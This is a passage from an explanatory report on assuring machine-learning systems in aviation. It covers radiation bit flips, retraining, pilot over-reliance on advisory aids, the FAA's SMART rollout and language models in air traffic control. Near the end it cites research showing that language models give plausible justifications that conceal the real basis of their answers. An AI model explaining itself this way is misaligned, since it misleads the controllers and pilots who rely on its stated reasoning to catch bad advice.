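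The two open-source code generators could not handle the recurrent part of the weight model, which carries information from one time step to the next, so the team rebuilt that model by hand in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software. They also had to adjust the exported files manually to make them work with the generators, and each adjustment could introduce a mistake.

### A weight sensor made of software

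Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so crews usually rely on a deliberately pessimistic total of the weights of the empty helicopter, crew, fuel and payload. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates the weight during take-off from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second for 12.5 seconds. The network's estimate could improve terrain warnings and maintenance planning. The team assumes that the estimator needs assurance level C.

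The requirements are an average error of at most 3% of the maximum take-off weight and an R² above 80%. On 2,110 test samples, the model had an average error of 1.9% and an R² of 84.9%. To see how much these results depend on chance, the researchers used bootstrapping, drawing 10,000 new test sets at random from the original samples. At 99% confidence, the average error was below 2% and R² was above 82.8%. Bootstrapping doesn't test how the model behaves in conditions missing from the original samples. The average also doesn't limit the worst error, which matters more for a terrain warning.

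The standard recurrent network was poorly suited to avionics because it needed exponentials, which are slow to calculate, and its intermediate values could grow without limit. The team replaced the functions responsible with a clamp, which sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. They then used a formal method to show that the intermediate values fit the chosen number formats. The clamp changes the model, which may then need more training to regain its accuracy.

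This time the researchers required outputs identical to the last bit. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler, number format and compiler settings, and eight matched the trained model on every test input. The ninth differed because the compiler had used fused multiply-add, and a stricter setting restored the match. Matching outputs let the team apply the trained model's accuracy measurements to the installed model, but one compiler option can invalidate this argument.

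### Answers that arrive on time

The helicopter weight estimator must produce an answer within one millisecond. Neural networks usually have a more predictable running time than much conventional software, whose running time can depend on which branches it takes. The estimator performs the same fixed loops for every input. Valot and colleagues measured its speed on two avionics processors but did not calculate its worst-case running time, which also has to allow for delays in fetching data from memory and for other programs on the same chip.

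A good typical inference time is not enough, because some answers can still arrive late. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, a 2026 paper on medical equipment, requires 99% of inferences to finish within 100 milliseconds as one of two conditions for acceptance. At ten inferences a second, that condition alone would still allow 360 late answers an hour. In the processor studied, the general-purpose cores and graphics cores share one path to memory, so an unrelated program can delay the network without touching its code or data.

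Ordinary avionics processors are often too slow for large vision networks, as the onboard computer was in Daedalean's flight tests. Graphics processors would be much faster, and cockpit displays already use them for drawing. But they run thousands of small tasks at once, in an order that depends on scheduling hardware whose details manufacturers often keep secret. Their drivers and mathematical libraries are also large and often closed-source, and a developer who uses them in a critical function has to supply evidence for them too.

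Research on worst-case running time still covers only small parts of a program. Rochange and colleagues (2025), cited in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), worked on bounding the time of a single thread block, one of many groups of tasks that a program sends to the chip. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) discusses running several networks and combining their outputs by vote. This redundancy adds to the chip's load, and it helps only if enough of the networks finish before the deadline.

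### When radiation changes a weight

Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce neutrons and other particles that can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. In a 32-bit floating-point number, one bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent *e* and the other 23 give the digits of a number *m* between 1 and 2:

value = ± *m* × 2^(*e* − 127)

A weight of 0.5 has *m* = 1 and *e* = 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a particle flips the first bit of *e*, *e* becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last bit of *m* would change the weight by only 0.00000006.

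Conventional software has the same problem. If a program stores an altitude of 35,000 feet as a 16-bit integer, flipping the top bit gives 2,232 feet, a plausible altitude. But the program has relatively few such critical values, and engineers can find them by reading the code. A network may have millions of weights, most of which hardly matter individually.

Simulations support the second point. *Machine Learning in Space* (2024) flipped 19,800 randomly chosen single bits in the weights of image networks, and most flips had a negligible effect. However, one flip in an exponent bit changed a value from about 12 to 53 billion. The effect of a flip can also depend on the original value. In *TreeFI* (2026), flipping the same bit position in different values passing through a network could leave its accuracy intact or sharply reduce it.

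Real radiation also hits parts that such simulations leave out. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), the accuracy of a small network that recognises handwritten digits was stable during 20-minute runs in a neutron beam but fell abruptly in two of six four-hour runs. The researchers suspect that faults outside the stored weights contributed.

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a more troubling failure, in a commercial board that was running an image classifier while exposed to protons, with none of the protection a real system would have. In one sequence, the classifier got 61 images right and then labelled the next 39 "bird", though none of them showed a bird. The answers arrived at the normal pace, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The wrong answers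 continued until the test procedure reloaded the chip's configuration and the model. A watchdog that checks only whether the computer is still running would have missed the failure.

The researchers were studying space electronics, but their results can be roughly converted to aviation. Engineers commonly assume about 6,000 energetic neutrons per square centimetre per hour at 40,000 feet. If the protons in the test did similar damage, the monitored exposure equalled about seven million flight hours. The test produced two episodes of wrong answers, but the researchers had kept results for only about two-thirds of the runs, so the rate would be about one episode every two to four million hours. That rate would be acceptable for a failure classed as major but too high for one classed as hazardous. Two events are far too few to give a reliable rate, and memory chips differ greatly in their sensitivity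 to radiation.

Avionics engineers have long had defences against flipped bits. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, lists many of them in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Error-correcting memory repairs many flips automatically, but not those inside the processor. Separate computers can vote on a result. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, Daniels and colleagues also kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, so the software could detect a corrupted copy and restore it.

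Because frozen weights should not change, the computer can easily check them against a checksum, a short number calculated from all of them, and reload them if it no longer matches. The helicopter estimator does this when the power comes on, so it would not catch a bit that flipped an hour later. Its clamp limits the output to a fixed range, which stops a huge model weight from producing an absurd result but can also hide the fault. If a corrupted value pushes the output to the top of that range, the system reports the maximum take-off weight, which a crew might well believe.

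Keeping three copies of every weight would triple the memory a network needs. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) therefore copies only the weights that an analysis of the network ranks as critical. This saves memory, but the protection depends on how accurate the ranking is and doesn't cover faults elsewhere on the chip.

### The A320 recall

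On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet suddenly pitched down. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, this probably happened during a switch between two of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings.

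Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Industry sources told The National that about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the global A320-family fleet, needed action (*Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*, 2025). EASA ordered airlines to replace version L104 of the flight-control computer with the earlier L103+ before the next flight. It warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

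Investigators have not published proof of a bit flip. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian solar research centre, reports that Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but a bit flip. SIDC also notes that no solar particle storm was under way that day, which makes a cosmic ray from outside the solar system a more likely cause than a particle from the Sun. The NTSB investigation remains open, and the ELAC's software design is a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, mentions a malfunction of the computer but not radiation.

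Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that had too little software protection and that the other computers did not cross-check, but calls this a guess. If so, a conventional update weakened a defence that engineers had understood for decades. Learned functions will need the same defences, and developers cannot assume that a network's tolerance of most bit flips replaces them. The recall also shows why it is useful to keep an earlier approved version, since airlines could go back to L103+ within days.

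### A small edit and a new round of training

Suppose engineers lower the limit for identifying a blue lamp from 2.8 to 2.7 volts. Only readings between those two values should give a different result. The engineers can find every part of the program that uses the limit, test the new range and rerun the old tests. This analysis can go wrong when parts of a program share memory or processor time, but the engineers can at least tell from the code where to look.

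Retraining has no such boundary. Take a model with one parameter, *f*(*x*) = θ*x*. If training raises θ from 0.5 to 0.6 to correct the answer at *x* = 1, the answer at *x* = 3 also changes, from 1.5 to 1.8. In a larger network, one small training step on an input *x* changes the output for another input *x′* by approximately

−η × *c* × Σ (∂*f*(*x*)/∂θⱼ) × (∂*f*(*x′*)/∂θⱼ)

Here η is the step size, *c* is how quickly the loss rises with the output at *x*, and the sum runs over all the parameters. The output for *x′* stays the same only if the sum is zero, which happens when the two inputs depend on different parameters or the terms cancel. Developers who add photographs of wet runways to the training data may therefore change the model's output for snowy ones.

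Overall accuracy can conceal such damage. Imagine that an old model gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong and its replacement only 80. The new model may have corrected 60 of the old errors and introduced 40 new ones. A standard comparison uses only these 100 changed results:

(60 − 40)² ÷ (60 + 40) = 4

This number would exceed 3.84 by chance about one time in twenty, so the improvement is probably real. But if the 40 new errors all involve aircraft crossing from the left, the new model may still leave a pilot worse off.

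Regression testing has to look at those new errors individually. Developers can compare results separately for each operating condition and keep a set of critical cases that no new version may fail. They can also run the old and new versions on recorded flights and have people examine only the images on which the two disagree, rather than label every image. This misses mistakes that both versions make. Developers also need new test data from time to time, because repeated comparisons on the same images bias the results.

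Valot and colleagues make retraining easier by storing the helicopter model's parameters separately from its code. A new set of parameters then requires no changes to the code or its documentation, as long as the parameters stay within limits the team has defined. Those limits help prevent numerical overflow but don't ensure that the new weight estimates are right, so the team still has to repeat the tests of accuracy and stability for every new set.

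### Different in five years?

A frozen model does not change on its own after certification, and conventional avionics software also gets updated, as the ELAC update shows. The specialist who told Hayes and Skogstad that an AI system may be different five years after certification, but expected conventional software to be the same in ten, therefore overstated the difference.

The worry still has some basis even if nobody retrains the model, because operating conditions can drift away from the training data and the hardware may change. Aircraft types stay in service for decades, longer than many processors stay in production. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that any change to the platform running the model requires an impact analysis and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. A replacement chip or compiler could change how numbers are rounded, which could alter a borderline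 answer even though the model's weights are the same.

With periodic retraining, the model really will be different in five years, but through a series of versions that somebody can test, approve and withdraw. EASA includes performance monitoring and configuration control, meaning a record of exactly which version is installed, in its framework for AI assurance. How often developers update matters a great deal. If each version had a 2% chance of introducing a serious hazard that testing missed, twenty quarterly updates would bring the chance of at least one to

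1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

over five years. The 2% is invented, and the same arithmetic applies to conventional software. It adds to the case for updating rarely.

The interviewee's description is a much better fit for a model that learns in flight. Two aircraft with such a model could leave the factory with identical software and behave differently a month later. The evidence for approval would have to cover every set of parameters that the learning process could reach, not only the initial ones. EASA's current proposal avoids this problem by "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems", as the agency told Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*.

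### Aircraft that adapted in flight

Engineers wanted adaptive controls long before neural networks were practical, because an aircraft responds differently as its speed and altitude change. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft flown by NASA and the US Air Force, had a control system called the MH-96 that continually adjusted its own gain, which determines how strongly the controls react to an error. The system raised the gain until it detected a small oscillation, then lowered it. The MH-96 used a fixed rule rather than machine learning, and it worked well on many flights.

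On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance affected the X-15 as it climbed, and the pilot, Michael Adams, apparently misread an instrument. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at around 120,000 feet, in a steep dive. The MH-96 then drove it into a rapid pitching oscillation and failed to reduce the gain as the air thickened. Air density rises roughly fifteenfold between 120,000 and 62,000 feet, so the same movement of a control surface had an increasing effect as the aircraft descended. The aircraft broke up at about 62,000 feet, killing Adams.

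The adaptive system was only one factor in the accident, but the way it failed is also relevant to learned controllers. It adjusted the gain using measurements of the aircraft's motion, much of which the system itself was producing. Once the oscillation had driven the controls to their limits, the feedback that should have lowered the gain no longer worked.

In the 2000s, NASA tested neural networks that adapted in flight on a modified F-15. In one series, software locked one side of the horizontal tail to imitate a jam, and pilots flew in formation with the network's adaptation on and off. Adaptation generally improved the response in pitch but also made the aircraft tend to oscillate in roll as the pilot and the controls reacted to each other. Pilots adjust their inputs when an aircraft's behaviour changes, so engineers have to test how the pilot and the network adapt together. In 2010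 and 2011, NASA flew simpler adaptive controllers on an F/A-18, partly because they were easier to analyse.

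## What learned advice leads pilots and controllers to do

Pilots adapt to software that only gives advice, much as NASA's test pilots adapted to a network that changed how the aircraft responded. They may look out of the window less if a camera system points out traffic, and they may not search for a fourth suitable airport if a tablet lists three. In Macrae's framework these are affordances, the uses and ways of failing that a design makes easy. They affect safety because the case for using learned advice usually depends on a person noticing when it is wrong.

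In the earlier invented example of a camera system that looks for traffic, the estimate of one failure in 10 million hours depended on pilots overlooking only one in 100 of the conflicts that the camera missed. If they come to trust the camera so much that they overlook half of those conflicts, the failure rate rises 50-fold, to one in 200,000 hours, even though the model is frozen.

### Advice without a known trigger

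A conventional warning usually has a trigger that pilots learn in training. For example, a light might come on when a tank holds less than 400 kilograms of fuel. The pilot then knows what to check (the fuel gauge) and what the light doesn't account for (the headwind, for instance). If a working light stays off, the pilot can conclude that the tank holds at least 400 kilograms.

Suppose a learned aid advises landing at an airport short of the destination. It may have combined fuel, wind, past delays and forty other inputs, so the pilot can't confirm or refute the advice from any single reading. The pilot can only check it by making the whole decision again, which uses up the time the aid was meant to save. The absence of a warning is just as hard to interpret, because the aid may have ranked a problem as harmless or may never have received data about it.

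Pilots can rely too much on an aid even when they know what triggers it. In the simulator study *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message while the other engine indications stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Some conventional aids also lack readable triggers. ACAS X, for example, takes its advice from a table of millions of calculated values. Learned and conventional aids therefore differ only in how much work it takes to check their advice.

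### When checking makes things worse

People often assume that a pilot who questions the advice must be safer than one who always follows it. This depends on the numbers. Suppose that advice is right 98% of the time, and that a pilot catches half of the wrong advice but also rejects 3% of the right advice and errs each time. In 10,000 decisions:

| | Always accepts | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (of 200 cases) | 200 | 100 |
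| Right advice rejected (of 9,800 cases) | 0 | 294 |
| Wrong decisions | 200 (2%) | 394 (3.9%) |

In general, if *a* is the accuracy of the advice, *c* the share of wrong advice the pilot catches and *r* the share of right advice the pilot rejects, the pilot who checks is wrong at a rate of

(1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *a* × *r*

Checking advice is better than always accepting it only if *a* × *r* is smaller than (1 − *a*) × *c*, where *a* is the accuracy of the advice, *r* is the share of right advice the pilot rejects, and *c* is the share of wrong advice the pilot catches. If the advice is 98% accurate and the pilot catches half of the wrong advice, checking helps only if the pilot rejects less than about 1% of the right advice. A pilot who rejects 3% of the right advice would do worse than one who always accepts, even after catching all the wrong advice.

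Several changes would reverse the result. If accuracy falls below about 94%, as it easily can under distribution shift, the same pilot does better by checking. Rejecting good advice may also do no harm, because the second-best airport is often adequate. If only a third of those rejections led to a wrong decision, the pilot who checks would make 198 errors instead of 394. Errors also differ in severity. Turning down a sensible shortcut wastes fuel, while accepting a shortcut through a thunderstorm may injure passengers. Checking is the better choice once accepting wrong advice is about three times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

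The last two conditions probably hold quite often in aviation, so the example does not justify blind acceptance. But it does mean that telling pilots to be sceptical is not enough, because they need information that helps them tell bad advice from good.

### Thirty-two pilots and a crowded airport

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an aid lacks a relevant fact. Thirty-two professional pilots from German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flight hours, each chose an airport in three simulated diversions. All the pilots had a tablet that listed nearby airports with their runways, weather and flying time. One group of eight had only this information. For the second group, the tablet also recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. The third group got no recommendations, but throughout the flight they saw coloured hints about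 possible problems. The fourth group got both recommendations and hints.

In the third scenario, an airport closure forced a non-urgent diversion. The aid ranked Hanover first, but it had no traffic data, and Hanover was filling up. The researchers had told the pilots that the aid considered only the information in the table. Any pilot who asked air traffic control about congestion learned that Hanover was running out of capacity.

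| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided Hanover for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuous hints | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 0 |

A difference as large as six pilots against one would arise by chance about one time in 50. Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence of over-reliance, but the comparison makes the group without AI look better than it was. Two of its pilots avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, not because of traffic. Five of the eight pilots without AI ruled out Hanover because of traffic, against two of the eight with AI, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The experiment makes the effect plausible but does not establish its size.

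The pilots' comments support the explanation. Only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of traffic, and both were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. The tablet's coloured hints also had an influence. Several pilots found it hard to ignore the red marking on slightly wet runways, even though they considered the runways safe.

The other scenarios gave more favourable results. When a passenger needed urgent medical care, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI, so the aid made no visible difference. After an engine failure, 30 pilots chose the same Paris airport. Compared with pilots without AI, those with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner and those with continuous hints about 99 seconds sooner, though the 85-second difference is statistically weak.

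The aid used preset criteria, which pilots could read and edit, rather than machine learning. Its recommendations narrowed the pilots' search even though the rules were visible. With a learned aid, pilots would find it even harder to work out which facts had been left out.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes COMBI, a prototype learned aid of this kind built by European researchers. COMBI finds up to three airports in less than a minute, whereas a crew may need 12 to 15 minutes. It takes account of fuel, runways and passengers' onward connections, and the crew can query its selection. But a crew searching for a quarter of an hour may well talk to air traffic control and the airline, and either could mention that an airport is full. An aid that shortens the search also removes some of these chances to hear about a problem missing from its data.

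### What explanations did for controllers

Developers hope that explanations will help people recognise wrong advice. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reports what British controllers said as they watched two programs control aircraft in a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules and issues one instruction at a time, while Falcon searches for the best joint plan for all the aircraft involved. For each aircraft, the display marked the other traffic that had influenced the program's choice, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes.

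The markings let the controllers diagnose specific mistakes. In one case Hawk treated a slower aircraft as a constraint because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers considered the speed difference of 12 knots negligible and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. But in another case they could not work out why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. Falcon's complete plans contained more information, but one comment described them as "a lot to interpret".

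The controllers did not always trust a program they understood. They judged its instructions by the standards of good controlling, and thought less of it when it repeated a clumsy choice, even a safe one. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of British controllers and their instructors, similarly found that trust in this work develops through daily practice, which a display added late in development can't replace.

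The study is useful evidence about what controllers want to see, but it did not measure whether explanations improve decisions. The controllers watched without being responsible for the traffic, and Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part or how many wrong instructions they caught. Neither program had learned its behaviour from data.

Explanations can also increase blind trust, as they did in earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, some of them with experts. Displaying the model's confidence has worked better, provided it is accurate. Daedalean's networks were badly overconfident on runways excluded from training, so a confidence display would have misled pilots most at airports missing from the training data.

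Another approach is to withhold the recommendation until the person has made a first choice. This reduces over-reliance, but users dislike it, and the delay is undesirable in an emergency. Detailed explanations also take time. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) reserves its replays of each conflict and the chosen solution for training and later review, because they would burden controllers during routine work. Controllers on duty then have to rely on what they learned from those replays.

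### When people reject good advice

Controllers can reject a workable solution because they would have done it differently. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this in *Strategic Conformance* (2016). They recorded how 16 controllers solved simulated conflicts, then later showed each controller disguised versions of their own and a colleague's solutions, presented as advice from a computer. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly, but still rejected some of them. A learned adviser that imitates the average controller would therefore annoy many controllers, while one fitted to each controller would copy that person's bad habits.

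False alarms give people a better reason to reject advice. Suppose that one approach in 100 needs a go-around, and that a learned aid warns on 95% of those approaches and on 5% of the others. Over 10,000 approaches it gives 95 justified warnings and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its warnings are justified. Pilots who learn from experience to ignore the aid are being sensible, but they will eventually ignore a justified warning.

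Conventional systems have the same problem. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the crew of a Tupolev airliner followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The Tupolev collided with a Boeing cargo aircraft that was descending in response to its own TCAS advisory, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. Pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it. Authorities can require this because TCAS has a narrow task and has been in service for decades. Such a rule would be hard to justify for an aid whose error rate in unusual conditions is unknown.

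### Losing practice

Pilots are less prepared to spot a bad decision when they rarely make that kind of decision themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. Operators need more training as machines take over routine work, because they must still be ready for the rare cases that remain.

To look for such losses, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. Learned advisers mostly take over this kind of mental work.

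There is little evidence yet on learned advisers in aviation. *Training Challenges in Human* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, 2026) warns of over-reliance, under-use and fading skills, but reports no measurements of these. It also describes AI as continually adapting, which is not true of a frozen model. It usefully suggests that instructors could include ambiguous advice in simulator sessions and assess whether crews say aloud that they are unsure and then resolve the doubt.

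Evidence from medicine suggests that using AI advice may weaken people's ability to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop. Airlines could look for a similar effect by having crews plan some simulated diversions without AI advice each year.

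### Software as a colleague

The Hanover scenario suggests why the regulator in Hayes and Skogstad's interviews objected to attributing human qualities to software. If an experienced first officer recommends an airport, the captain can assume that the officer has at least thought about whether it is full. Software that ranks airports by fuel, weather and runway length can give the same recommendation even though its ranking does not account for whether the airport is full.

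Researchers nevertheless speak of "human–AI teaming", and some speak of digital colleagues. The teaming paper that describes COMBI, written at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, warns against treating language models as people, but it also describes assistants as having intent and forming goals. It sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, ranging from human-centred design to an organisation's readiness, and reports on their use with three prototypes. The paper argues for acting early because a series of accidents involving new automation followed when airlines replaced dials with computer screens.

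The Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype neural network for control towers, proposes the order in which aircraft use a runway and can explain a change on request. If the controller does nothing for a short time, the system puts the new order into effect. Doing nothing can mean that the controller agrees or is busy with another aircraft. Records of accepted advice would not distinguish between the two, so a high acceptance rate would be poor evidence of good advice. Requiring a click to accept would help somewhat, though people also click without reading.

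Another prototype, FOCUS, directs a pilot's attention instead of recommending a decision. It uses measurements such as heart rate and breathing to detect that a sudden event has startled a single pilot, then highlights the instrument the pilot should look at next. It helped airline pilots regain control quickly in two rounds of simulated lightning strikes, according to the teaming paper, which gives no figures. This approach leaves more of the judgement to the pilot, but highlighting one instrument draws the pilot's attention away from the others.

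The 165 requirements are a sensible checklist. The only evidence for them so far is that three design teams found them useful, which does not show that they reduce errors.

### SMART, the FAA's planning tool

The FAA's SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) gives AI-based advice throughout the United States. In June 2026 the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence to supply it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. The contract also covers a new data system for the agency's national command centre, according to the FAA's announcement (2026).

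SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather and airport capacity. It predicts how traffic will flow and where plans will conflict, which usually means a clash between schedules or routes long before two aircraft come near each other. The software suggests departure times and routes, which staff can pass on or ignore. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, according to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, also said before the launch that "humans will separate airplanes," according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

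The supplier's earlier product, Flyways, has suggested routes to dispatchers at Alaska Airlines since 2021. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reported that the airline credits Flyways with saving tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a Boeing 737 burns very roughly 750 gallons an hour, so a million gallons corresponds to about 1,300 hours.

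SMART went into use around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment, but the FAA extended the system to all 22 en route control centres on 10 November, after 50 days. By then it had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, according to FAA figures reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). That is fewer than four flights a day and a total of 30 hours saved. The figures do not include how often staff rejected a suggestion or a prediction was wrong.

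The FAA's public description of SMART names no model and contains no test results. In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause the tool until the agency had explained how it tested the models, including in severe weather and with degraded data. They wrote that some safety staff had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all, and they cited research on over-reliance among overworked people. They also asked whether staff can override a recommendation that their facility's managers have already accepted. This matters because a suggestion from software becomes much harder to ignore once a manager has endorsed it.

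Four days later, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee requested a federal audit. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that their letter raised the fear that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is mainly a fault of language models, and the FAA's description of SMART, which says it forecasts from schedules and weather, doesn't suggest that it needs one. The agency could settle the point by publishing what kinds of model SMART uses.

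Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied that the tool was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, calling the system "largely untested" and mentioning reports of retaliation against employees who had raised concerns. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly (The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*).

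The November letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributed it to a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART, which does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Nothing published so far contradicts this.

Duffy's answer is correct about who gives instructions to aircraft, but it leaves out workload. Suppose SMART predicts that a thunderstorm will clear a sector by three o'clock, and planners send 20 extra flights that way. If the storm stays, the controllers there, who are still responsible for separation, have to turn or delay those flights while handling their normal traffic. Older planning tools also rely on forecasts that can be wrong, so the useful test would be whether SMART overloads sectors less often than those tools did.

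The tool's role is also growing. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reported that the FAA used part of SMART to monitor a test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket in November. A wrong prediction about falling debris matters more than one about a late departure, and evidence that SMART saves fuel would not show that it is accurate enough for this purpose.

### Apps that become the main source

Pilots also use software that no authority has certified. The FAA's guidance lets airline crews run many applications on tablets without the approval that installed avionics require, as long as a failure would have at most a minor effect. Classifying a failure as minor assumes that the crew has another source for the same information and uses it. A pilot who finds the tablet clearer than the panel may gradually stop looking at the panel.

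If pilots come to depend on an app so much that its failure would be hazardous instead of minor, its target failure rate becomes 10,000 times stricter. Because the code has not changed, nothing prompts anyone to review the software.

Weather images have already caused this kind of trouble without machine learning. In 2012 the NTSB warned that radar images on cockpit displays and tablets can, in extreme cases, be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age shown on the screen. In that time a storm moving at 30 knots travels 7.5 to 10 nautical miles. The NTSB cited fatal accidents in which pilots had such images. The images were meant for planning a wide detour, but they looked good enough to use for finding a gap between storms.

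A learned app could make this worse by filling in missing data. If a network predicts a storm's current position from old radar data, the picture will look current and detailed whether or not the prediction is right. Developers can label the app "for information only", but how pilots use it in bad weather is better evidence of its role. An operator could record which source crews consult first and classify the app accordingly.

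### Language models in the cockpit and the control room

Language models are the most tempting uncertified source of advice because they answer almost any question in fluent sentences. That breadth also makes it hard to define their operational design domain. The inputs to a collision-avoidance network have numerical ranges, while a pilot can ask a general assistant about a landing distance, a foreign regulation or a strange smell. The EUROCONTROL teaming paper states that the EU's AI Act rules out such models for safety-critical systems, but the Act's list of prohibited practices does not include this use. In practice, the assurance requirements are a greater obstacle than the Act.

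Few researchers have published error rates for language models in operational tasks. Andriuškevičius and Sun report one for air traffic control in *Automatic Control with Human-Like Reasoning* (2024). They connected language models to a traffic simulator, where the models could look up aircraft and issue instructions. The best combination of model and tools resolved 119 of 120 conflicts, some involving four aircraft, and produced explanations in ordinary language.

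This was an impressive result in 2024, and current models are much more capable. But the result is weak evidence of safety. With one failure in 120 independent cases, the true failure rate could be nearly 4% at 95% confidence, and the researchers chose the best combination using the same scenarios they scored it on. Even at the measured rate, there would be two failures a day at a centre with 240 such conflicts a day. The simulation also did not include a controller, so it does not show how many failures a person would have caught.

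A spoken assistant has to understand the radio first. If it gets 5% of words wrong, independently of each other, it hears a ten-word instruction perfectly only

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of the time. Real errors cluster in noisy transmissions, and many are harmless, such as a missed "good morning". One wrong digit in an altitude is not. Developers should therefore report errors in call signs, altitudes and headings separately, since the overall word error rate treats them like any other word.

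A language model's explanations need particular caution because they are generated text and may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. A controller might therefore find the justification for bad advice convincing.

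The risk is lower when the assistant directs people to a source they can check. If it displays the relevant page of the aircraft manual, the pilot can read the landing distance there. A pilot who gets only the number has to trust the assistant much more, and a tired crew at night has little reason to open the manual if the last fifty answers were right.

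## Limits, monitors and fallbacks, and the risks they add

Pilots and controllers will not catch every mistake that a learned component makes, so engineers also put technical protection around it. They have four main ways of doing this, none of which requires anyone to understand the network:

- They can restrict where the component operates. In a German project for cargo drones, separate software ends the flight if a drone leaves its permitted area, so that it comes down before it reaches a town.
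- They can clip its outputs. If a learned controller requests 60 degrees of bank, a line of conventional code can pass on 25.
- They can check its inputs and discard a camera frame that is too dark or too unlike the training images.
- They can switch to a simpler system that they trust.

All four reduce the harm a bad output can do, but each can also contribute to an accident that would not otherwise have happened.

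### A simple system in charge of a complex one

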